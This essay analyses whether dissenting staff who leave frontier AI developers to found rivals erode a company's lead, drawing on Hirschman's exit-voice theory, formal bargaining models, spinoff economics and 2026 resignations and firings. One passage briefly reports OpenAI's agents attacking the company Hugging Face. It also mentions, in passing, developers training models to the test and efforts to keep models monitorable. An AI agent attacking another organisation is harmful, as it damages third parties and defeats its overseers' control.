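# When dissenting staff leave an AI developer to found a rival, and what this does to a frontier lead

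## What a frontier lead is and how departures could erode it

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and their staff disagree, sometimes sharply, about how fast to go and what precautions to take. Some of those who lose these arguments resign, and a few of them start a competing company, as the founders of Anthropic did after leaving OpenAI. If this happens often enough and the new companies catch up, the leading developer faces a threat from its own staff as well as from its existing rivals.

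A *frontier developer* is an organisation whose best AI model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all qualify. The leader's *lead* is the number of months its nearest competitor would need to reach the leader's present capability.

### Turning test scores into months

Tests of AI models produce scores, so a lead in months has to be converted from a gap in scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on that scale has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stood at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in September 2026. At 14 points a year, that two-point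 gap is a lead of a little under two months.

The other common method is to take the follower's score today, find the date when the frontier first reached it, and count the days since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for models whose trained parameters anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best placed of the new releases, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. This measure differs from the lead as defined above. It equals the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level only if the follower now progresses as fast as the leader did then. A follower short of computing power will take longer, and one that can copy the leader may take less time.

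The two methods can give quite different answers for the same pair of models. Epoch AI estimated that in the first months of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. Dividing 8 points by the yearly trend gives a lag of nearly seven months.

Measurement error also makes the size of a lead uncertain. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, at 161.3, with a confidence interval of 158.4 to 170.3. The width of that interval equals ten months of progress at the trend rate. Errors that affect all models alike should partly cancel in a comparison, so the gap between two models is probably better known than either score, but a lead of two or three weeks still deserves little weight. Outsiders can also test only what a company lets them test, so public scores understate the lead of a developer that is holding back its best model.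 In work that Globaia describes, the evaluation organisation METR arrived at a higher figure for Anthropic's rate of progress than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

### Being ahead and being alone

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks per model. That median understates how long a developer stays ahead, because a company sometimes overtakes its own model. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini in December 2024, and Google took the lead only at the end of March 2025, so OpenAI led for more than six months. Even so, OpenAI's year with GPT-4 looks like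 an exception.

Who is ahead also depends on the test. Astra led the overall index in September, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could each claim to lead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon that month on another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. Fable needed its most expensive setting to lead, and one setting lower the top models tied at 62, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon still led Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*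 (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from eleven fields, but called it bad at software engineering.

A high benchmark score also doesn't mean that a model can do the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the two best models earned 65% of the marks on average. The paper suggests that benchmarks overstate ability partly because test-makers calibrate them against earlier AI rather than people and favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train to the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

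*Unipolarity* means that one developer or project is so far ahead that no other can contest its decisions about advanced AI, which is a much stronger condition than leading. Writers on the subject often use the term "decisive strategic advantage", which Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) defines as enough technological and other advantages for complete world domination. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a slight lead may well not be enough for such an advantage. In its example, very advanced AI at capability level 30 might be decisive against a competitor at level 15 but not against one just behind, and the paper doubts that anyone can easily open so wide a gap. A private company faces a further obstacle because its own government starts with far more hard power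 and can step in and take control.

A short lead could still matter. If AI systems come to do most AI research, progress could accelerate enough to turn a two-month lead into an enormous difference in capability. Forethought treats this as fairly likely and says the result depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the acceleration is, which nobody yet knows. Anyone who expects this acceleration has reason to care about a lead of weeks, but without that expectation it is hard to see unipolarity in the 2026 scores.

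The size of a lead depends partly on how much followers can learn from the leader. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the current gap at six to seven months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, adopt efficiency gains that others have already shown to work, read blog posts, and benefit from leaked secrets and ideas shared at parties in San Francisco. The estimate is rough, but if it is close to right, following closely removes about half of the lead that would otherwise exist.

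Staff who leave are another such channel, and potentially a large one. They carry *tacit knowledge*, unwritten know-how that outsiders cannot easily copy, such as which experiments failed or how to keep a very large training run from going wrong. Their departure can also slow the company they left. A new firm whose founders came from an established firm in the same industry is a *spinoff* of that firm, and the established firm is its *parent*, even if the parent wanted no involvement.

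### One leader, one will

The usual reason for wanting one developer to be far ahead is the danger of racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would cut the time available for making AI systems safe, draw money and attention away from that work, and push otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. It adds that the least cautious party may decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers can each release a dangerous system and four judge it too risky, the fifth can still release it. On this view, a developer with no close rival could use some of its lead to slow down and test for longer.

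That reasoning depends on someone choosing to slow down, and the literature tends to treat that someone as a single person. This is the *unitary-actor assumption*, which treats an organisation as if it had one set of goals and one will, with no internal disagreement that matters. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises the leadership of a government-led project to keep open the option of abandoning rapid development if the evidence shows that it cannot be done safely. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about whether such a project is a good idea, describes a strategic choice "facing the United States". Forethought writes that a project with overwhelming superiority might hand power back to others, but that this would be "the project's choice".

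Treating the developer as a single actor is a normal simplification, and harmless for many questions. Forethought does look inside the company at one point, where it worries that a chief executive could outwit, collude with or ignore the board and the largest shareholders. But it considers only these senior figures and leaves out the researchers and engineers who build the system and could build another elsewhere. If the leadership decides to pause, some staff will think this a mistake that hands the future to a less careful rival, and if it decides to press on, others will think that reckless. Either group may include people whom investors would happily fund.

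The economist Albert O. Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for this situation in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A member of a tennis club whose courts are falling apart can join another club (*exit*), or she can complain to the committee or stand for election to it (*voice*). She may also put up with the courts because she has played there for twenty years and her friends are there, and that attachment is *loyalty*. A *dissenter* at an AI company, meaning anyone on the staff who disagrees with the leadership's decisions on safety or strategy, whether or not they say so, has the same options. But exit can do more harm to an AI company than to a tennis club, which loses only one subscription when a member leaves, because a departing group of senior researchers might found a better company.

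### The argument in five premises

The claim that a leader will lose its lead to its own former staff breaks down as follows.

1. A leader's safety and strategy decisions provoke disagreement that it does not accommodate.
2. Some dissenters leave.
3. Some leavers found competitors.
4. Some of these competitors reach the frontier.
5. Their arrival shortens the lead by more than would have happened anyway.

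Conclusion: a leader cannot both ignore internal disagreement and keep its lead, unless it can close the exit.

*Accommodation* in the opening premise means a change in decisions, resources or authority that gives dissenters enough of what they want for them to stay. Evidence that leaders did not accommodate dissenters would be a record of what staff asked for in particular disputes and how the leaders responded. Such a record will be lopsided, because public resignations leave letters and interviews, while a team that quietly gets the extra computing power it wanted and stays leaves almost nothing. It is therefore easy to overestimate how often leaders refuse.

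People leave every company, so the second premise is nearly trivial unless staff left because of the disagreement, which is hard to establish. A researcher who leaves over safety may also have a lucrative offer, and a founder raising funds has a strong incentive to say the split was over principle. Statements made at the time, and by people on both sides, are better evidence than recollections after the new company has succeeded.

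A list of famous founders cannot show how often people who leave an AI developer start a company, because it omits everyone who left and did something else. Most people who resign could also join an existing competitor, a university, a government body or a charity, or stop working for a while. Similarly, working out how often breakaway companies reach the frontier requires data on all of them, including those that failed, sold themselves or turned to something narrower, and measurements of their models' capability. Money raised is evidence of what investors expect, not of what the models can do.

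The fifth premise is the hardest to test, because testing it means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the founders had stayed. It is also hard to satisfy, because a lead is measured against the *nearest* competitor. If an established rival is already two months behind, a spinoff that gets to within six months leaves the lead unchanged. To shorten the lead, the spinoff has to become the nearest competitor, slow its parent by taking key people, or speed up other rivals, for instance by showing them that some method works. The same people might have shortened the lead just as much by taking jobs at the established rival.

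The premises are also about what some departing staff do, while the conclusion is about what a leader cannot do. A single company that went from dissent to the frontier would make the first four premises true, but would show only that a leader runs a risk. The conclusion requires the steps to happen fairly reliably. For illustration, if each of the five had a four in five chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time. But a leader with thousands of staff faces this chance repeatedly, and one successful breakaway may be enough. The argument also has a gap at the end, because a rival can shorten a lead without ending it. The same modest gain by a rival could displace a developer that is two months ahead but leave one that is a year ahead, as OpenAI was after GPT-4, still in front.

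So the conclusion can fail at any of the five steps, or even if all five hold. It also has an exception for leaders that have made it impractical for dissenters to leave and compete. If a leader ignores its dissenters and stays ahead, a defender of the argument can always reply that the exception must apply. That reply is worth something only if the defender can identify the obstacle, such as a contract that bars staff from joining or founding a rival, pay they would forfeit by leaving, or a supply of computing power that nobody outside could match.

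## When staff with a disagreement leave instead of arguing

The argument begins with the claims that a leading developer does not accommodate some of its staff's objections and that some of the objectors leave. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* treats these as one problem, because how much attention managers pay to a complaint depends partly on whether the person making it could go elsewhere, and whether she goes depends partly on how much attention she expects.

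He thought that complaints get much of their effect from a credible threat to leave, because a manager who can ignore a complaint may not be able to ignore a resignation. But he also thought that people complain less when leaving is easy. Arguing takes effort and may fail, whereas a new job solves the problem at once for the person who takes it. So on his theory, making it easier to leave can make an organisation either more or less responsive.

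Hirschman's claim about who leaves first is the most worrying one for an AI company. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools. These parents were also best able to tell the school what had gone wrong. The school loses their complaints, and it has little reason to improve because its budget barely depends on whether they stay. He thought a monopoly might be better here, since the most demanding parents would have to stay and would keep complaining.

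If the researchers most worried about safety are the first to resign from an AI developer, its next risky decision will meet less resistance. The leadership may not mind. Hirschman pointed out that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into voluntary exile. The comparison with parents leaving a school is imperfect, though, because the parents all want better teaching, while some of an AI company's staff want more caution and others want more speed. Selective departures could therefore push the company either way. The staff who care most also may not be the ones who can leave most easily.

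### The exit-voice-loyalty game

Hirschman never turned his theory into a formal model, so it is hard to say exactly when he expected voice to work. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) recasts the theory as a game between a citizen and a government. The game carries over easily to a researcher at an AI company (the member) and the company's leadership (the leader).

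Before the game starts, the leader has taken a benefit from the member. This benefit has a value of 1, and every other quantity is expressed as a multiple of it. For a safety researcher, the benefit might be a month of testing that the leadership promised and then cancelled to release a model sooner. The member can leave, stay silent or object. If she objects, the leader either restores the benefit or refuses. If the leader refuses, the member chooses again between leaving and staying.

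Three more numbers determine what happens. E is what the member gets by leaving, where staying silent and putting up with the decision counts as 0. c is the burden of objecting, which covers time, goodwill and perhaps the risk of losing her job. L is what her staying is worth to the leader. Both c and L are above 0.

| What happens | Member gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Member leaves at once | E | 1 |
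| Member stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| Member objects, leader gives way | 1 − c | L |
| Member objects, leader refuses, member leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Member objects, leader refuses, member stays | −c | 1 + L |

We solve the game by starting at the end, after the leader has refused. The member has lost c by objecting whether she stays or leaves, so she leaves if E is above 0 and stays otherwise. The leader can foresee this. If E is 0 or less, the leader gets 1 + L by refusing, which is more than the L it would get by giving way. If E is above 0, the member would leave after a refusal and the leader would get 1, so it gives way only if L is above 1. A member who knows that the leader would give way compares the 1 − c she would get by objecting with the E she would get by leaving at once.

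For example, if c = 0.2 and L = 1.5, a member with E = 0.5 gets 0.8 by objecting and 0.5 by leaving. She objects, and the leader gives way to get 1.5 instead of 1. With the same c and L, a member with E = 0.9 leaves immediately, since she gets 0.9 by leaving and only 0.8 by objecting. Her objection would have succeeded and left the leader with 1.5 instead of 1, but she had no reason to make it.

A credible threat to leave is necessary for influence in this game but not sufficient. A researcher with a great offer elsewhere still has no influence if the leader values the disputed decision more than keeping her. Clark, Golder and Golder also think that Hirschman had part of the causation backwards. He wrote that people often decide whether to leave based on how well voice might work, but in the game voice works only because the member could leave.

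E is how much a member gains by leaving rather than staying, so it depends on the friends, projects and unpaid shares the member would give up as well as on the outside offer. Loyalty in Hirschman's sense, an attachment to the organisation, would lower E. Clark, Golder and Golder instead use the word for staying silent, which members in their game do because they have no better option. An outsider who sees a quiet research team therefore can't tell whether its members agree with the leadership, are attached to the organisation or have no better option.

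### Guesses about who would leave and who would listen

A leader that knows all these numbers should never get into the dispute. Clark, Golder and Golder add an opening move in which the leader decides whether to take the benefit. If L is above 1, E is below 1 and the member has a credible exit, the leader does not take it. The member with E = 0.9 then stays, since keeping the benefit gives her 1.

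People with this much power rarely have to use it publicly. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, the political scientist Leonard Schoppa retells one of the game's illustrations. The Wallenberg family controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market, and even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low without the family having to ask. The equivalent at an AI company would be a release plan that the leadership never proposes because it expects key researchers to walk out. The public record contains no trace of such plans, so it overrepresents disputes in which the leader did not need the objectors or misjudged them. This is another reason to distrust counts of how often leaders refuse.

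Misjudgments are common because both sides have to guess. If the leader can't tell members who would leave from members who are bluffing, it may give way to both, which benefits staff who couldn't in fact leave. Given the payoffs above, the leader does best to give way if it thinks the chance that the objector would leave is above 1/L. With L = 1.5, that is two in three.

The member's guess about whether the leader would listen matters just as much. If she is unsure, she objects only if she puts the chance above c/(1 − E). With c = 0.2 and E = 0.5, that threshold is 40%. If a better offer raises E to 0.7, the threshold rises to about 67%. A leader with a reputation for ignoring its staff will therefore lose people who never raised the matter, including some whose demands it would have met. The same reputation does less damage when outside offers are poor.

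### Adding a rival to the game

In Clark, Golder and Golder's model, the leader loses only L when a member leaves. An AI leader can lose more, because the person who leaves may found a competitor. Let R, which is not part of their model, be the leader's extra loss when that happens. If the leader refuses and the member leaves to found a rival, the leader now gets 1 − R instead of 1. The leader gives way if L > 1 − R, or equivalently if L + R > 1.

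Suppose L = 0.7, so the leader gets 0.7 if it gives way. If it refuses and the staff leave without founding a rival, it gets 1, so it refuses. If they would found a rival and R = 0.5, refusing gets it only 0.5, so it gives way. The prospect of a rival also makes the leader give way to less certain threats. When the threat might be a bluff, the probability that it is real must exceed 1/L for the leader to give way without the prospect of a rival, but only 1/(L + R) with it. If L = 1.5 and R = 0.5, that threshold falls from two in three to one in two.

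Most people who resign don't found a rival, so a sensible leader would multiply R by the chance that this person will. If the chance is one in ten and L = 0.7, the leader gives way only when R is above 3, meaning that it would lose more than three times as much from the rival as the disputed decision is worth. That is easy to believe when the dispute is over a month's testing, but much harder when the leader thinks its whole future depends on the decision. So the threat of a rival should win dissenters many small concessions and few large ones.

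A higher R makes a leader more likely to give way to an objection, but it may not make staff more likely to object. Investors willing to fund a formidable rival also make leaving more attractive to its founders. If their money raises E from 0.5 to 0.9, the member in the earlier example leaves instead of objecting, even though the leader now has more reason to keep her. The leader therefore has to make its offer before anyone complains. If E rises above 1, no offer limited to the disputed decision will keep her, and it becomes doubtful that she left because of the dispute.

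The leader can also lose other staff by giving way. Suppose the cautious researchers are worth 1.5 to it, and another group, worth 0.8, would resign if it delayed the release. If we ignore rivals for simplicity, the leader gets 1.5 by giving way and 1.8 by refusing, so it refuses even though L for the cautious group is well above 1. The published game cannot produce this result because it has only one member with one demand. Real companies face this conflict whenever they have to choose between speed and caution.

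### Voice without a threat

The game also limits the leader to restoring all of the benefit or none of it. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006), the leadership can prevent departures by choosing a suitable policy. Voice in this model is the capacity to take part in setting policy. It takes resources to develop, and it earns members a share of what the organisation gains when they stay. This seems closer to what usually happens inside a company. If the leader offers the member with E = 0.5 a share of 0.6 of what she lost, she stays. Even a leader with L = 0.7, which would never restore the full benefit, then gets 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 instead of 1. A leadership can settle on two weeks of testing instead of four, but it has less room to compromise over whether to build a system at all.

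Schoppa's deeper objection is that both models wrongly treat politics as a fight over a fixed pie in which only people who can leave have any power. On his reading of Hirschman, organisations respond when members can leave easily and also when they cannot leave at all, because trapped members have a strong reason to organise. They respond least in the cases in between. His example is a market with three carmakers that all sell unsafe cars. Customers can switch, but switching doesn't get them a safer car, and it removes some of the pressure that might have produced a campaign for safer ones.

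Employees of AI developers may well be in this middle zone. A researcher who thinks her company is moving too fast can easily join another, but if all of them are racing, the move doesn't fix what she objected to. The leaders of each company may even benefit from swapping critics with their competitors.

Schoppa also objects that the models assume away the hardest part of protest, getting many people to act together. If most people join, each gives up little and the protest usually works, but if few join, it fails and they may be punished, so each person's choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. He draws on Luis Medina's argument that sudden shocks that affect many people at once can move a group from silence to action, and so can friendship networks in which a few well-connected people set an example. Schoppa thinks both work best on people with few alternatives. If he is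 right, a leading developer that keeps its staff from leaving may make its dissenters better organised.

Clark, Golder and Golder also assume that the leader harmed the member deliberately and knows it, whereas Hirschman had in mind a decline that managers would want to reverse if they knew about it. Schoppa stresses that leaders learn from voice where they have gone too far. Many safety disputes are at least partly about facts. A researcher who shows that a monitoring system misses dangerous behaviour gives the leadership a reason to change course, whether or not she might resign. The game's bleaker assumptions fit better when the dispute is about how much risk to accept for the sake of speed.

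### Four ways to leave

R is large for only some departures. When a researcher leaves the industry to teach or rest, the leader loses her work and nobody else gains it. The lead may shrink a little because the leader slows down.

An employee who joins an existing rival damages her former employer's lead more directly than one who founds a new company. Her knowledge goes to a company that already has the computing power and staff to use it, and if that company is the nearest competitor, anything it gains narrows the lead. Founding a rival takes longer and may fail, but the founders can take a whole team with them and add another company that decides for itself what is safe, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

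Other departing staff start organizations that don't compete with the leader, such as charities, policy groups or independent evaluators like METR. The leader loses skilled staff, but these organizations don't build a rival model. Their scrutiny could still affect the lead, since a damaging evaluation can delay a release, but the delayed release could just as well be the nearest competitor's.

Any of these options can give a researcher a credible threat. If L is high enough, a leader may have to give way to someone whose only alternative is a university post, even though she would never build a rival. The content of the disagreement probably affects which exit she chooses. Someone who thinks nobody should be building frontier AI at the present pace has little reason to found another frontier developer, so the most alarmed dissenters may be among the least dangerous to a lead. Founding a rival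 makes more sense to someone who thinks the leader is careless and wants a careful company at the frontier, or who thinks the leader is too slow.

### The staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been candid with it. Staff who thought the board itself was the problem signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI. Altman returned after a majority of employees threatened to quit, and the board's membership changed, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Layoffs 2024* (2024).

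The case met all the conditions of the game. Microsoft gave much of the staff somewhere to go at the same time, and a board that lost most of its employees would have had little left to oversee. Schoppa's account of collective action also helps explain why the letter gathered signatures so quickly. Altman's dismissal was a shock to everyone at once, and each new signature made signing less risky. Other parties also wanted Altman back, so the letter was probably not the only reason the board reversed its decision.

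The episode is good evidence that a mass threat to leave can overturn a decision at the top of a frontier developer, but not that safety dissenters can do so, because these employees wanted their chief executive restored. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly played a key role in trying to remove Altman and later supported his return, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The majority's threat defeated whatever concerns the board had acted on. A small group of worried researchers could not have made the same threat, and if they had won, their colleagues might have threatened to leave. The staff were also threatening to join an established company, so the episode does not show that they could have founded a competitor.

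### Researchers' influence in 2026

By 2026 a small number of researchers had much more bargaining power as individuals. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for staff had pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies let their researchers criticise them freely on social media. In the game's terms, E and L were high and c was low. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, which is close to what the game predicts.

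Her clearest example is political. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

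OpenAI disputed the explanation. Its spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that what the company sees in its own technology, and how fast that technology is advancing, ultimately drive its policy positions. Other sources told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash and to closer scrutiny after safety incidents. Since some regulation looked inevitable, companies preferred to shape it. All of these pressures favored the same positions in 2026, and nothing in the public record shows how much each one mattered. The employees who claim influence also have an interest in being thought influential, and the company has an interest in appearing to follow the evidence.

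Even by the employees' account, OpenAI conceded fairly little. It lost no computing power or time when Brockman didn't make a political donation, and the sum was smaller than the largest pay packages for individual researchers. Supporting an audit bill could be a greater burden, but the bill would bind competitors too. None of this required the company to give up any of its lead. This is roughly what we would expect if leaders give way when the disputed benefit is small compared with what they would lose, though one company in one year is weak evidence.

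The pressure extended beyond OpenAI. Researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, Curi reported, and more than 1,000 people backed a petition on "pacing the frontier" while employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were signing such letters. A campaign across several companies is a reasonable response to the carmaker problem, because it doesn't depend on any one company being a better place to go. It also makes dissent less likely to produce new competitors, since people who want the whole industry to slow down gain little by adding a company to it.

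### Resignations and dismissals

Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading companies, including OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. This is a fairly clear case of a dissenter leaving, since he stated his disagreement as he left. But he objected to the race itself, and he still objected after moving from one competing company to another. David Robinson also resigned, from OpenAI. Neither man is reported to have founded a competitor.

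Coxon's departure prompted others to speak up, at least in the short run. Several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns, and Jasmine Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, responded with her own warning about rushing towards AI that improves itself. Hirschman came to accept that exit can prompt voice in this way. In 1989 East Germans began leaving through Hungary's newly opened border, and many of those who stayed protested to demand change. It is unclear whether the people who spoke up after Coxon left will keep doing so, and Coxon himself can no longer argue from inside Anthropic.

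Three weeks after these exchanges, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had been posting critical views. Korbak had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. In its first statement, OpenAI did not name the three but said they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and broken the trust essential to its work.

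The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said the company had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. The letter said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still follow what the models are doing and why, and that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety above the company's near-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

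OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company denied that the decision had anything to do with raising concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said the investigation had found a breach beyond what the letter described, but declined to say what the breach was, citing its practice of keeping employment matters private.

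Korbak's account and OpenAI's first statement both connect the dismissals with an outside evaluation body, but they differ on whether the contact broke the rules and why OpenAI acted. Both could be partly right, because a company can punish a real breach more severely when the person is also a critic. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated similar breaches by employees who had not criticised it, which is not public. In an earlier case with some similarities, OpenAI reportedly dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner worked on the team responsible for controlling future superhuman AI, and Silicon described him as an ally of Sutskever. It was unclear then, too, what information had allegedly been leaked.

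These dismissals are not exits in Hirschman's sense, because the leader made the choice. They matter to the second premise mainly because they affect the staff who remain. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about their case had discouraged open disagreement, while OpenAI said that critical debate happens there every day. If staff believe the researchers, c rises whatever OpenAI's real motive was. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.6, what the member with E = 0.5 would get by objecting falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so she leaves.

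OpenAI meanwhile accepted much of what the letter asked for. It said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and agreed that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. It had already been working on both, so these may not count as concessions. But its response shows that a company can agree with its critics on substance and still part with them. It then loses whatever they would have contributed by staying, and they are free to join or found another company.

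## Why disagreements inside firms produce new competitors

The argument's third premise is that some people who leave an AI developer after losing a disagreement will found a competing company rather than join an existing rival, teach or start a charity. AI companies are too few and too young to show how common this is, but economists have traced the origins of new firms in older industries, in one case back to the 1890s.

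*Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) reports that spinoffs made up a fifth or more of new firms in many innovative industries and consistently did better than other start-ups. Spinoffs are also common outside American technology. The International Growth Centre's *Employee Spinoffs and the Formation of Teams* estimates that they made up between a sixth and a third of new firms in Brazil's formal private sector from 1995 to 2001, although that count includes firms that entered a different industry from their parent's.

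These figures come from tracing new firms back to their origins, so they don't show how likely a given company is to produce a spinoff. The American car industry gives a better idea. It had 725 entrants by 1966, of which 145 were spinoffs from only 88 parents, according to *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Thompson and Klepper, 2005), so about seven in eight car makers never produced one. But leading companies produced far more than their share. Olds Motor Works, an early leader, had seven, as did Buick and General Motors combined. In semiconductors, Fairchild had 24.

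### A model of leaving

Klepper and Thompson explain spinoffs by disagreements about strategy. In their model, the right strategy is a point θ on a line, such as the best size of car to build. The firm chooses a strategy x, and its value is A − (θ − x)², where A is its value under the right strategy. Missing θ by 2 lowers the firm's value by 4, and missing it by 4 lowers it by 16.

Nobody knows the target, θ. The managers start the firm with the same best guess of it, and then each keeps receiving noisy signals about it, such as a conversation with a customer or a failed experiment. They honestly tell each other what they now believe. The firm adopts a weighted average of their estimates, and a manager's influence is the weight on his estimate.

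A manager whose estimate differs from the firm's choice by Δ thinks the firm is giving up Δ² in value. If founding a company costs k, the manager leaves as soon as Δ² is at least k.

For example, suppose four managers think the best strategy is 2, and a fifth, who has a fifth of the influence, thinks it is 7. The firm chooses 3. That is 4 away from the fifth manager's choice, so he thinks the firm is losing 16, the square of the distance. If starting a new company would cost 20, he stays. Then a new chief executive stops listening to him. The firm moves to 2, the loss he sees rises to 25, and he leaves, although nobody has changed their mind about the right strategy. If the new chief executive had doubled his influence instead, the firm would have moved to 4 and the loss he sees would have fallen to 9.

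In this model everyone wants the firm to do well, whereas in the exit-voice game the leader knowingly takes something from the member. But nobody bargains, and Klepper and Thompson deliberately leave out the harm a spinoff can do by competing with its parent. So the model can explain why people leave a well-meaning company, but it can't predict what a leader who foresees the competitor would offer them to stay.

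### Why the managers don't talk it out

The theory has trouble explaining why honest managers would disagree. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who know each other's conclusions, cannot disagree. If an equally sensible colleague reaches a different estimate from mine, she must have seen something I haven't, so I should move towards her estimate, and she should move towards mine for the same reason. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later showed that two such people will reach the same estimate if they keep exchanging revised ones. Rational managers who talk to each other should therefore never disagree enough to split.

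Thompson and Klepper's 2005 version of the model gets round this by assuming that people trust their own evidence too much, which they call solipsism. Suppose one manager's evidence points to 10 and another's to 2, both sets of evidence are equally good, and neither manager had a strong view beforehand. If they are rational, both settle on 6. But if each gives their own evidence three times the weight of the other's, one settles on 8 and the other on 4, and further discussion doesn't bring them together. This assumption is modest, and laboratory experiments give it some support.

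The 2005 model implied that better firms would have fewer spinoffs, but the data show that they have more. The 2009 version therefore attributes the mistake to the colleagues of the manager who leaves. In some firms, one manager has better information than the rest, but the colleagues don't recognise this and treat that manager's evidence as no better than their own. The manager weighs everything correctly and leaves in frustration.

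The same split can happen because the person leaving is overconfident or because the colleagues who stay are too slow to see that the leaver is right. In both cases a confident person leaves after failing to persuade the others, so the resignation itself gives outsiders no evidence for either explanation. A safety researcher who resigns in protest, for example, may understand the danger better than anyone else in the company, or may be too impressed by their own experiments.

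Aumann's result also applies only to disagreements about facts. Two managers can agree that a release has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because one of them minds the risk more. Klepper and Thompson exclude this possibility by assuming everyone has the same goal. If a safety dispute is about how much risk is acceptable, it is not surprising that it persists, and new evidence may never settle it.

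### Which firms lose people, and when

In the model, spinoffs are rare at first because the founders begin in agreement. They become more common as managers receive different signals and their estimates diverge, then rarer again as evidence accumulates and everyone's estimates approach the truth. In cars, lasers, semiconductors and law firms, the rate at which firms produced spinoffs rose until they were about 14 years old and tended to fall afterwards. Disk drives and tyres didn't show this pattern. Klepper and Thompson admit that the eventual fall depends on the right strategy staying the same. That seems a poor assumption for AI, where each generation of models raises new questions about what is safe to release, so I would not expect these splits to become rarer as AI companies age.

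If the theory is right, spinoffs should also become more likely when a firm gets a new owner or chief executive, because incumbent managers lose influence, as in the example above. Spinoffs do become more likely after these changes, particularly when the newcomer is an outsider. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, since there is no obvious reason a takeover would give employees better ideas.

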